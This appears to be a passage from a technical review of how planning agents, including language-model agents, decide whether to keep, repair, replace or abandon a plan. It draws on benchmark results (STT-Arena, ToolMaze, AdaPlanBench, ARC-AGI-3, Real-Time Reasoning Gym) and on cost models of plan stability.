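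| Player | Persistence bias | Nets filled | Best option chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept its first goal throughout 30 of its 40 games and abandoned it only once in each of the other 10, so Molinaro and colleagues could not calculate its bias. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may play differently.

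Gemini and Qwen were about equally persistent, but Gemini filled five more nets. Qwen was much less prone than GPT-5 to persist too long, yet it filled fewer nets, probably because it chose worse when it switched. Judged only by the number of nets filled, Qwen might wrongly appear to have a greater problem with commitment than GPT-5. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too often and filled the fewest nets of the four.

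An agent can make a poor move without being committed to an earlier intention. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. The task had only 142 possible states, so they could calculate the best moves exactly. At each step, the model received the current grid but no record of its earlier moves, so it had no earlier intention to keep to, yet it still made poor moves. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

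## When a plan breaks: repair it, replace it or give up the goal

An agent that stops to reconsider must then decide what to do about its plan. Suppose the delivery robot has ten actions left when it finds the lift out of order. It can repair the plan by taking the stairs and keeping everything else. It can replace it with a new plan, which may visit the offices in another order. Or it can give up the delivery and tell the sender.

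The Tileworld experiments don't help much with this choice, because the agent is alone on the grid and a route to one hole has few parts worth keeping. A longer plan has more worth keeping, and other people may have made plans that depend on it.

### How much of the old plan survives

Repairing a plan isn't necessarily quicker than replacing it, even though most of the planning is already done. In 1995 Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved that, in the worst case, reusing a plan takes as much computation as planning from scratch. Changing the old plan as little as possible can take even more, because the planner must also work out how much it can keep.

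Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, gave a different reason to repair. People who watch an agent or work with it rely on it to do what they expect, so a new plan should stay close to the old one. They called this closeness stability and measured it by counting the actions that differ:

```
distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan
```

If the robot replaces two lift rides with two flights of stairs, it drops two actions and adds two, so the distance is 4. If it makes a new ten-action plan that shares four actions with the old one, the distance is 12.

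Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with a repair method built on an existing planner, LPG. In the timed version of DriverLog, a test problem in which drivers deliver packages by truck, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0 per cent (Tewari, 2026, *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*). Replanning sometimes kept only 15 to 20 per cent of the original plan. Repair was also faster (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025, *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*). This is compatible with the 1995 proof, which concerns only the worst case.

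The 66 per cent may include actions that still worked. A planner that starts afresh does not favour the old plan over an equally good one, so it will often change things that didn't need changing.

The distance measure treats a plan as an unordered set of actions, so two plans with the same actions in a different order are at distance zero, even if a client who expected her parcel in the morning now gets it in the evening.

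### Saving time, staying close and keeping promises

A client waiting for a robot to deliver her parcel cares whether it arrives when the robot said it would, not how many of the robot's actions have changed. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) argue that researchers had treated several different problems as one. They describe replanning as solving a new problem, with a new starting state and perhaps new goals, under constraints that come from the old plan. Those constraints depend on why the old plan matters.

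| Aim | What the new plan should keep | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plan quickly | Nothing | Planning time |
| Make the change easy to check and explain | As many of the old actions as possible | Number of old actions dropped |
| Honour promises to others | The results that others are counting on | Number of promises broken |

The paper calls these promises "commitments", meaning obligations to other agents rather than an agent's persistence with its own intentions. The change in the world may have made some old actions or promises impossible to keep, so the planner treats each of them as a soft goal. It can leave a soft goal unmet, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

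Talamadupula and colleagues simulated a warehouse to test whether one aim could substitute for another. Forklifts take packages from shelves, transports carry them, and packagers wrap them. A package may fall off its carrier, or a carrier may break down and need a tow truck to take it to a garage. The researchers counted each interaction between agents in the original plan, such as delivering a package to a packager, as a promise. They generated 48 problems with 1 to 12 packages and ran the same planner on each one under each of the three aims, with a 90-minute limit.

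Each approach did best on its own measure. Replanning without constraints was faster by orders of magnitude, and the planner designed to keep old actions kept the most. But that planner generally broke the most promises, even more than the one that ignored the old plan.

A new plan can keep most of the old plan's actions and still let other agents down, because the few actions that change may be the ones those agents were waiting for. An action that stays in the plan may also no longer have its intended result. Suppose a robot has promised a lawyer a contract by noon. One new plan keeps nine of the ten original actions but delivers the contract at two o'clock. Another keeps only four and delivers it on time. The lawyer would prefer the second plan, even though the first is far closer to the original.

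The speed result seems to contradict Fox and colleagues, who found repair faster, but the difference probably comes from the methods. Their repair program modified the old plan, whereas the warehouse planner always planned from scratch, with similarity to the old plan as an extra requirement. Its long planning times therefore show that this way of staying close to the old plan is slow, but not that repair is slow in general.

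The evidence on promises comes from a single invented warehouse where breaking any promise carried the same penalty, but it is enough to show that a stable plan isn't necessarily reliable.

### Broken travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of repairing a plan and replacing it. It takes holiday itineraries that a traveller has already accepted and makes a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. In 500 cases, one thing goes wrong. A valid itinerary still exists in 375 of these. In the other 125, the traveller has insisted on a hotel that is no longer available, so the right answer is to report that the trip is impossible. In another 200 cases, all solvable, two or three things go wrong at once.

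They tested three strategies:

- **Replacement.** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, builds a new itinerary. It makes no attempt to resemble the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair.** A program called IPyHOPPER divides the trip into tasks and subtasks. It redoes the smallest task that contains the failure, and moves up to a larger one if that doesn't work. It uses no language model.
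- **Local editing.** A language model adds, replaces or deletes single items and leaves the rest alone. It gets one more round of edits than there are disruptions.

A repaired itinerary counted as a success only if it was complete, met all the original requirements and avoided whatever had become unavailable. The last two columns cover only successful repairs and give the figure for one disruption and then for several.

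| Strategy | Language model | Success, one disruption | Success, several | Items changed | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 93.0% | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65% / 57% |
| Replacement | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 85.5% | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65% / 57% |
| Replacement | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 84.0% | 6.6 / 9.0 | 65% / 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 96.8% | 89.0% | 1.0 / 2.2 | 93% / 87% |
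| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 67.0% | 1.0 / 2.1 | 93% / 86% |
| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 75.5% | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92% / 87% |
| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 67.0% | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92% / 86% |

With one disruption, hierarchical repair solved 484 cases and the best replacement system solved 485. Repair usually changed one item, while replacement changed six or seven. A traveller who has already told her friends where she is staying would prefer the repair.

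With several disruptions, the best replacement system moved ahead of the repair system, solving 186 cases to its 178. Both systems solved 167 cases, only the replacement system solved another 19, and only the repair system solved another 11. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the lead is weak evidence that replacement works better.

Repair typically took about two seconds, but in 12 of the 200 harder cases it was still searching at the five-minute limit. Local editing never changed the plan much, but it used 17 to 42 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as replacement with the same model.

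Local editing did worst when a flight, a hotel and an attraction all failed together. With Gemini, it solved only 19 of those 50 cases. One likely reason is that the parts of a trip depend on one another. A replacement flight may arrive too late for a museum visit that was still available, so an agent that replaces only the items that failed can leave the trip unworkable.

No strategy was best on success, stability and computation together. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the three systems differed in their feedback and in the limits on how long they could try, as well as in how much of the plan they redid. Replacement changed so much of the itinerary partly because the solver had no instruction to keep any of it. A solver with a penalty for each change, like the one in the warehouse, might have kept more.

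### Putting a price on change

Whether the stability of a repaired trip makes up for a slightly worse hotel depends on how much the changes matter to other people. Tewari turned this into a formula in November 2026. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with agents. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses a possible financial interest in the paper's themes.

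In the model, V is the value of the best plan still available after the disruption, and W is the value of giving up and doing something else, such as handing the job to a person. The price is the loss each changed action causes everyone who relied on the old plan.

```
repair:   V − quality lost − cost of repairing − price × distance of repaired plan
replace:  V − cost of new plan − price × distance of new plan
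give up:  W
```

Say a new plan costs 6 points to make. A repair costs 3, but the repaired plan is worth 4 points less than the best new one. If changes are free, the robot loses 7 points by repairing and 6 by replacing, so replacement wins by 1. Repair wins only if the price is high enough to make up that point:

```
           quality lost + cost of repairing − cost of new plan
price ≥ ---------------------------------------------------------
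         distance of new plan − distance of repaired plan
```

In the lift example, the distances were 12 and 4. The threshold is therefore 1/8, or 0.125 points per changed action. If each change actually costs people half a point, the robot should keep the worse plan:

| | Cost of making it | Quality lost | Price of the changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| New plan | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

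If V is 20, repairing the plan is now worth 11 points and a new plan 8. Handing the parcel to a colleague might be worth 10, so the robot should still repair the plan. If the damage were worse, and a repair would cost 5, lose 8 in quality and change ten actions, it would be worth only 2 points. The robot should then hand over the parcel, even though it could still make the delivery itself.

Under the model's assumptions, the agent should therefore repair shallow damage and, beyond some threshold of depth, either replace the plan or give up the goal. Depth counts the failed action and every later action that depended on it. In a plan of ten actions, each needing the one before, a random failure means that 5.5 actions need checking on average. If the plan consists of two independent chains of five, the average is 3, and if no action depends on any other, it is 1. These figures are upper limits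 on the damage, because later actions may still work after a repair. The robot that takes the stairs reaches the same floor as it would have by lift, so the rest of its plan still works.

Tewari also considers what happens as planning becomes easier, as it may with language models. If the example deducted no points for making a new plan, replacement would win by 7 points instead of 1, and the penalty for each change would have to reach 0.875 before repair was better. Without either penalty, the ideal agent would discard its plan after every disturbance. The only remaining reason to keep a plan would be that others depend on it, so a designer who wants a predictable agent would have to include a penalty for changes in the agent's objective.

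Tewari checked the mathematics on thousands of random cases and found no violations. The checks confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but can't show that the assumptions fit real agents. The paper also compares the model with Fox's and Yuan's results, but only qualitatively.

The warehouse experiment raises a more specific doubt about the formula, which penalises every changed action equally. In that experiment, the planner that minimised changed actions broke the most promises. If the robot's clients care about delivery times, a designer should penalise late deliveries instead. The inequality would keep the same form, with broken promises in place of distance, but the robot might choose a different plan.

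Giving up a goal also breaks promises. The model has no separate penalty for this, so the designer has to subtract the harm from W. If she forgets, her robot will abandon deliveries too readily.

### Do language-model agents notice and revise?

The formula applies to an agent that knows its plan has failed. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents built on language models can recognize this. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the world partway through a task. In ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the agent's software tools fail. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) doesn't change the world but hides some of the rules.

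| | STT-Arena (May 2026) | ToolMaze (June 2026) | AdaPlanBench (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One of nine kinds of event, such as a deadline moving or a route closing | A tool returns an error or a false result, either once or permanently | The agent learns of a constraint only when its plan violates it |
| Tasks | 227 | 400, each run without a fault and with four kinds of fault | 307 household tasks |
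| How success is judged | Code checks the final state, and a language model judges the impossible tasks | The agent must finish the task, or stop if it has become impossible | Language models check the constraints and rate whether the plan would work |
| Models | 20, plus one that the researchers trained | 9 | 10 |
| Best result | Claude Opus 4.6, 35.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46.3% across the four faults, after a warning | GPT-5, 67.8% |

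Models released since then may do better. In all three benchmarks, the environment does not change while the model generates its answer, so unlike the Tileworld, they do not penalise slow answers.

In a typical STT-Arena task, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic. After it dispatches a vehicle, an emergency order makes the clinic close at noon instead of five, and the insulin must now arrive by ten. The agent has to look up the opening hours again, see that its plan no longer works, and send a faster vehicle by a direct route.

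The most common failure was to repeat the same calls with nearly the same details instead of checking the current state. Hui and colleagues blame this on overcommitment to the model's first line of reasoning. Such an agent behaves like a blind bold agent in the 1991 experiments, except that it has already received the information that should have stopped it.

How a problem appears strongly affects whether an agent notices it. Zhu and colleagues compared error messages with false results that look normal, such as a negative number of items in stock. The table shows the average share of faults that the nine models recovered from after a prompt warned them that tools might fail.

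| | Tool fails once | Tool fails permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| False result | 28% | 18% |

Agents dealt well with errors that went away when they tried again, but they were much less likely to find the other route that a permanent error required. False results were harder still, because the agent first had to notice that something was wrong. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of tasks when all the tools worked and about 6 per cent when one returned false results. The warning raised the second figure to about a quarter, so part of the problem was that the model did not expect false results from its tools. These scores are a fair test of attention only where the false result contains a clue, such as a negative stock count, because even a careful agent has no reason to question a believable wrong number.

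Agents that noticed a failure often misunderstood it. In STT-Arena, some mistook a ban for an error in the details they had entered, so they changed the details and tried again. Others made a sensible change but stopped without checking that it had worked. For example, an agent might reassign some vehicles without noticing that they could not carry the whole load.

These failures do not explain every low score in STT-Arena, because the tasks also require ordinary skill with tools. Hui and colleagues retested four models without the mid-task changes. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably. A model's score on tasks where nothing goes wrong is therefore a poor guide to how well it recovers.

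Training can reduce the failures. Hui and colleagues took records of successful attempts, had a language model remove blind retries and add missing checks, and trained a small model on the result. After further training by trial and error, its score rose from 10.6 to 27.2 per cent, similar to the scores of much larger open models. The same generator produced the training and test tasks, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of task.

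### Mending one part and breaking another

AdaPlanBench tests plan revision on its own, because the agent is told exactly what is wrong with its plan. An agent asked how to get the wrinkles out of a suit might suggest an iron and learn that there isn't one. Its next plan might use a lot of heat, which the user turns out to dislike. In the main experiment, each task had about 20 hidden facts about the house and 22 about the user's preferences. The agent describes its plans but never carries them out, so only its knowledge changes.

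Agents usually satisfied the constraints but ended up with a plan that wouldn't work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a plan that broke no constraint in 91 per cent of tasks, but only 35 per cent of its final plans also passed the judges' ratings for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Forgetting the constraints was not the main reason, since three of the four models tested gained less than 3 percentage points in accuracy when Liu and colleagues listed all the known constraints at every turn.

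They also told agents which ratings a failed plan had fallen short on and let them revise it. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that respected every constraint fell by 20 to 40 points, because the models fixed the reported fault and undid things that had been right. Local edits to an itinerary can fail in a similar way, such as when a new flight conflicts with a visit that was fine before. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) found that language models coped less well with disruptions as itineraries grew longer.

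An agent can also choose between repair and replacement itself. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave web-browsing agents 104 tasks on live sites. An agent that got stuck had to judge whether its plan could be saved, then either continue from the last step that had worked or start again. One such round substantially raised the success rate of their main model, GPT-5 nano. The revised plans resembled human plans less than the originals did, but the agent could carry out more of their steps, presumably because it had by then seen how the site worked. The study compared agents with and without this round, so it can't show how often the agent judged its old plan correctly.

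Most of these agents' problems would have remained even with better plans. Given plans written by people, GPT-5 nano still succeeded at only 36 per cent of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and in a tenth of the failures it repeated the same action more than three times. An agent that can't tell whether the plan or its execution is at fault may replace a sound plan.

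### Credit for giving up

An agent can persist with a hopeless task, for example by repeating a useless action, or it can abandon a task it could still have finished. A benchmark can reveal both mistakes only if giving up is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the four benchmarks differ widely in this respect.

| Benchmark | Cases where giving up is right | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 125 of 700 | Reporting that the required hotel makes the trip impossible |
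| STT-Arena | 30 of 227 | Recognising that the task is impossible and telling the user |
| ToolMaze | 200 of the 1,600 with faults | Stopping cleanly when the only route to the goal is permanently blocked |
| AdaPlanBench | None | Stopping without a valid plan always counts as failure |

Credit for recognising impossible trips can decide which system scores higher. With DeepSeek as the language model and one disruption, replacement solved 338 of the 375 possible trips and local editing solved 318. But local editing recognised all 125 impossible trips, while replacement recognised only 85, so local editing had the higher total, 443 to 423.

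In STT-Arena, the five leading commercial models correctly identified 52 to 59 per cent of the impossible tasks as impossible, a higher success rate than they achieved even on the easy tasks. GPT-5.4 mini identified 7 per cent. The model that Hui and colleagues trained improved from 10 to 64 per cent, a much larger gain than on any level of solvable tasks.

Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent gives up when it shouldn't. An agent that declared every task impossible could score up to 13 per cent in STT-Arena, more than three of the 20 models. On the single-disruption trips it could score 25 per cent. Suppose two agents face 80 possible tasks and 20 impossible ones:

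| | Possible tasks completed | Possible tasks abandoned | Impossible tasks recognised | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that gives up readily | 50 | 24 | 18 | 68 |
| Agent that never gives up | 68 | 0 | 0 | 68 |

The two totals are equal, but the agents need opposite corrections. An experimenter therefore has to report wrongly abandoned tasks separately from botched attempts.

The tests also treat impossibility as the only good reason to stop. Yuan and colleagues do not let an agent relax a traveller's requirements, so if her required hotel has closed, the agent earns credit only by refusing the task, even though she might gladly accept the hotel next door. In the Tileworld, an agent can gain by dropping a goal that it could still achieve but that is no longer worth the effort. None of the four benchmarks rewards this.

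## Environments that keep moving while a language model reasons

In the tests of mid-task change, as in most tests of language-model agents, the world changes only between the agent's turns. The test program sends the model an observation, waits as long as the model takes to answer, carries out the chosen action and only then updates the world. The delivery robot with two competing requests would earn the full 6 points in such a test whether it compared the requests for three seconds or for an hour. Such a test removes the penalty for slow thinking that Pollack and Ringuette built the Tileworld to impose.

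Pausing the environment while the model reasons does no harm when testing some kinds of work. In programming, for example, the files in a software project mostly stay the same while an agent thinks. But a test with pauses can't show whether the same model would decide in time if it were running a warehouse.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on grids, in which the player must work out both the goal and the rules without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games are turn-based. One game has guards and moving patrols, but they cannot catch the player while the model is thinking. The score depends on how many actions the player needs for each level, compared with the median for people who completed that level. A model can therefore think for an hour before every move without lowering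 its score.

ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model of November 2026, a score of 100 per cent on an adapted setup. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The setup is the software that passes observations to the model and keeps its records. The standard setup is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The adapted setup uses features from the model's developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because they measure different things.

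ARC Prize published more detail about an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which it tested at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning appears to matter a great deal in the standard setup but hardly at all in the adapted one, so a score reflects both the model and its setup.

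The setup also affects whether an agent keeps to its plan. If the model's reasoning disappears after each move, it can keep an intention only by writing it down, and an agent that seems to change its mind may just have lost its plan. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

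### Three games that do not stop

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, whose three games advance at a fixed rate whether or not the model has finished thinking. If the model doesn't respond in time, the game applies a default move.

| Game | What changes meanwhile | What makes it harder | Default move |
|---|---|---|---|
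| Freeway | Cars drive along the eight lanes the player must cross | A crossing that takes more steps | Keep going the same way |
| Snake | Apples appear and soon vanish | More obstacles | Keep going the same way |
| Overcooked | A scripted partner works in the same kitchen | A longer counter to walk round | Stand still |

The gym measures time in tokens. The world takes one step each time the agent has generated a set number of them, which the experimenter can fix at 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000. This converts thinking into planning time, as the simulated clock did in 1991:

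```
                                  tokens of reasoning
planning time in game steps = ---------------------------
                                tokens per game step
```

A plan that takes 20,000 tokens is ready within one step at the slowest setting, but takes five steps at the fastest. Because time is measured in tokens, the computer's speed doesn't affect the results, which avoids the timing noise of the 1990 experiments. On the service that Wen and colleagues used, a token took about 0.047 seconds, so one step of Freeway lasted the equivalent of about 3 to 25 minutes.

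Wen and colleagues compared three main designs, all built from DeepSeek models. The reactive agent uses V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one move per step. The planning agent uses R1, which reasons at length. It thinks about the state it started from for as many steps as it needs, then carries out the moves it planned. The combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. R1 keeps reasoning, and near the end of each step V3 reads the latest state and R1's unfinished reasoning and picks a move. The Tileworld agent of 1990 also reasoned and acted in parallel, but its acting cycle could only carry out planned moves, whereas V3 can depart from the plan.

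The table gives each agent's average score over the three games. Each game's score comes from 32 runs and lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best result Wen and colleagues observed, not necessarily the best possible.

| Difficulty | Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
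| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The reactive agent's score doesn't depend on the time allowed, because it always answers within the step, but it falls steeply as the games get harder. In one Snake game, the agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent does best when it has plenty of time and scores almost nothing when it has little. In the same game, it recognized that the nearest apple was a trap, but the snake kept moving while it reasoned, and it hit a wall by following its outdated plan.

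That failure is worse than any a bold agent could suffer in Kinny and Georgeff's 1991 experiments. Their agent stood still while it planned, so its route was still correct when it set off, even if the hole had disappeared. The snake keeps moving while the model reasons, so the finished plan may start from a position the snake has already left.

Cutting the reasoning short does not solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 after 4,000 tokens at every step, its average score at medium difficulty was about 0.01, because it had usually not yet chosen a move. Boddy and Dean's anytime algorithms, by contrast, have an answer ready when they are interrupted. In the combined agent, V3 partly makes up for R1's lack of an answer by turning its unfinished reasoning into a move.

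The combined agent has an advantage because it runs two models. When the two had to share a limited rate of output, the agent still scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, well above either model alone. It also kept its lead when Wen and colleagues ran the games in wall-clock time, at six minutes per step.

The combined agent does not always lead. In medium-difficulty Snake, the planning agent won by 0.96 to 0.83 with 32,000 tokens per step, and the reactive agent won by 0.48 to 0.42 with 4,000. With a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, the reactive agent averaged 0.42 on the hardest games at 4,000 tokens per step, and the combined agent averaged 0.39. Combining the two designs helps most in the middle of the range, where there is too little time to plan before each move but enough for the plan to still be useful when it is finished.

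### Training a model against the clock

In AgileThinker the designer decides how much time each model gets, and the best division varied between games. When a step lasted 8,000 tokens, V3 did best with about 5,000 of them in Freeway but about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, wanted a single model to learn for itself when to go on thinking and when to act. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by trial and error in their own versions of Frogger, a road-crossing game, and Snake. They used three methods together:

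- **Practice in real time.** The game moves on while the model reasons, so the model loses reward when it thinks for too long.
- **Observations during reasoning.** Each new state of the game enters the model's context as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of a line of thought. Without this, the model would finish reasoning about a state that had already passed.
- **A gradual increase in speed.** Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step and works down to the target. If the target is 50, the allowance shrinks by about a fifth every 40 rounds of training.

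Each game had three training tasks and one unfamiliar task used only for testing. In Frogger, the model learned to cross the road, to cross it through numbered checkpoints, and to cross it sideways. The unfamiliar task was to cross and return to the starting cell. In Snake, the unfamiliar task was to eat five numbered items in order.

Schneider and colleagues added the methods one at a time in Snake. The table shows the share of available reward the model earned.

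| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens per step | Familiar, 50 | Unfamiliar, 200 | Unfamiliar, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| In real time | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Plus observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Plus a gradual increase in speed | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Practice in real time made the largest difference. The new observations helped mainly at the slower speed, perhaps because the model can make little use of them with only 50 tokens per step.

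Schneider and colleagues report average gains of 33 per cent on familiar tasks and 55 per cent on unfamiliar ones over the strongest baseline that had not learned to reason in real time. These averages cover both games and all the speeds tested, from 400 tokens per step to 50. Judging by the paper's other averages, this baseline was a model that acted without reasoning, and the gains are percentage points of the available reward.

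A closer baseline was trained with a fixed limit on its reasoning, equal to the length of one game step. The new model outscored it by about 18 points on familiar tasks and 22 on unfamiliar ones. Because both models were trained under time pressure, this comparison better tests whether a model gains from deciding how long to think.

In the unfamiliar Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, the model with the fixed thinking limit was never late, but 76 per cent of its games ended in a wrong move. The new model won 69 per cent of its games, lost 19 per cent because a car hit it while it was thinking, and lost 12 per cent through wrong moves. A model trained in a game that pauses while it thinks was hit while thinking every time. At 400 tokens per step, the fixed-limit model won slightly more often than the new one, 97 per cent of games against 95. Choosing how long to think therefore helps most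 when time is short, at least for one small model in two simple games.

The gradual increase in speed would be hard to reproduce outside a simulator, because a designer can't slow down real traffic while her robot learns.

### Planning too often in a world that waits

An agent can also perform worse by planning too often even when the environment pauses, so that planning uses no game time. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning When to Plan* with two such environments. One is Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft in which the player gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights monsters. In the other, the agent searches a network of points but can see only those nearby.

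They first prompted Llama 3.3 70B, without further training, to write a plan at fixed intervals, and ran 100 games at each interval. Then they trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to decide at each step whether to write a new plan or keep the old one. The table gives the results in Crafter.

| Model | When it planned | Reward | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
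| Large, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Small, trained | When it chose | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model did best when it planned every four steps. When it planned at every step, it used more than three times as many tokens and lost nearly all of the benefit. In the network search, the version that planned at every step also backtracked most often. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the loss to instability, since a model that repeatedly writes imperfect plans keeps changing direction.

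A language model that replans may replace a good plan with a worse one, so it has a reason to keep its current plan besides the time replanning takes. The cautious agents of 1991 lacked this reason because their plans were always correct, and replanning could only delay them.

The best planning frequency also depended on the model, so planning every four steps is not a general rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network search as it planned more, apparently because the task was easy enough for it without a plan.

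Training had two stages. The small model first imitated 1,024 games in which the large model planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then it learned by trial and error. The first stage was necessary, because without it a model that could choose when to plan scored only 0.210 after trial-and-error training, less than the 0.274 of one that never planned.

Paglieri and colleagues first deducted reward for frequent planning, but the models often stopped planning altogether, so they removed the deduction. The model still came to plan less often and write shorter plans during training, even though planning took no time in the environment and no longer reduced its reward.

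According to another language model used as a judge, the trained agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. Before the practice stage, the figures were 16 and 35 per cent. Even after practice, about two in five plans were neither completed in that time nor replaced for a good reason. The agent never collected diamonds, the game's final achievement, on its own, but it did with plans written by people, so it could evidently carry out better plans than it could write.

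### Plans that expire before they are ready

If the world changes faster than an agent can plan, each new plan may be out of date by the time it is finished, whatever rule the agent uses to decide when to replan. In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to a conventional route planner that has no language model and usually finishes within milliseconds.

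The experiment used three grid maps in which each cell alternated between open and blocked, staying open for 10 to 100 seconds at a time. For each problem, it compared how long the planner took with how long its route remained usable. The route had expired before the planner finished in 0.6 per cent of cases on a map of large rooms and long hallways, 10.8 per cent on a map with randomly placed walls, and 11.1 per cent on a map of small regular rooms.

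A route can expire this quickly because it fails if even one of its cells closes before the agent arrives. Suppose a route crosses 500 cells, and the agent's spare time at each cell is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 seconds. A delay of a hundredth of a second would make the agent miss a given cell on only one trip in 5,000, but it would make the agent miss at least one of the 500 cells on nearly one trip in ten.

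An agent whose route has expired must plan again, and the next route may expire too, so the agent could stay at its starting point indefinitely. Thomas and colleagues did not test repeated attempts, so the percentages measure how often a single round of planning finished too late. A planner might avoid some of these failures by allowing for its own running time and planning for a slightly later start.

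Their alternative is to plan for every possible starting time in advance. Their example is a robot that has to wait for a restaurant to finish cooking a meal. It can deliver the meal by a fast road in 10 minutes or a slow one in 20, but a freight train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. The best plan depends on when the meal is ready:

| Departure | Best plan | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Fast road | 10 minutes later |
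| 3:20 to 3:30 | Slow road | 20 minutes later |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train, then fast road | 3:50 |
| After 3:40 | Fast road | 10 minutes later |

The method builds such a table by finding the best plan for the earliest start, working out how long that plan stays the best, and searching again from the moment it no longer is. Thomas and colleagues proved that the table grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Once the table is built, the agent can look up its plan in under a microsecond on average.

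The table also shows how much stopping to think would delay the robot. If it is ready at 3:10 and spends ten minutes considering another job, it arrives at 3:40 instead of 3:20. If it is ready at 3:30, it can think for ten minutes and still arrive at 3:50. The delay here depends on when the robot stops to think, whereas in the Tileworld examples each tick of thought caused the same delay. A rule for reconsideration could use the table to put off a long comparison until the robot would have to wait anyway.

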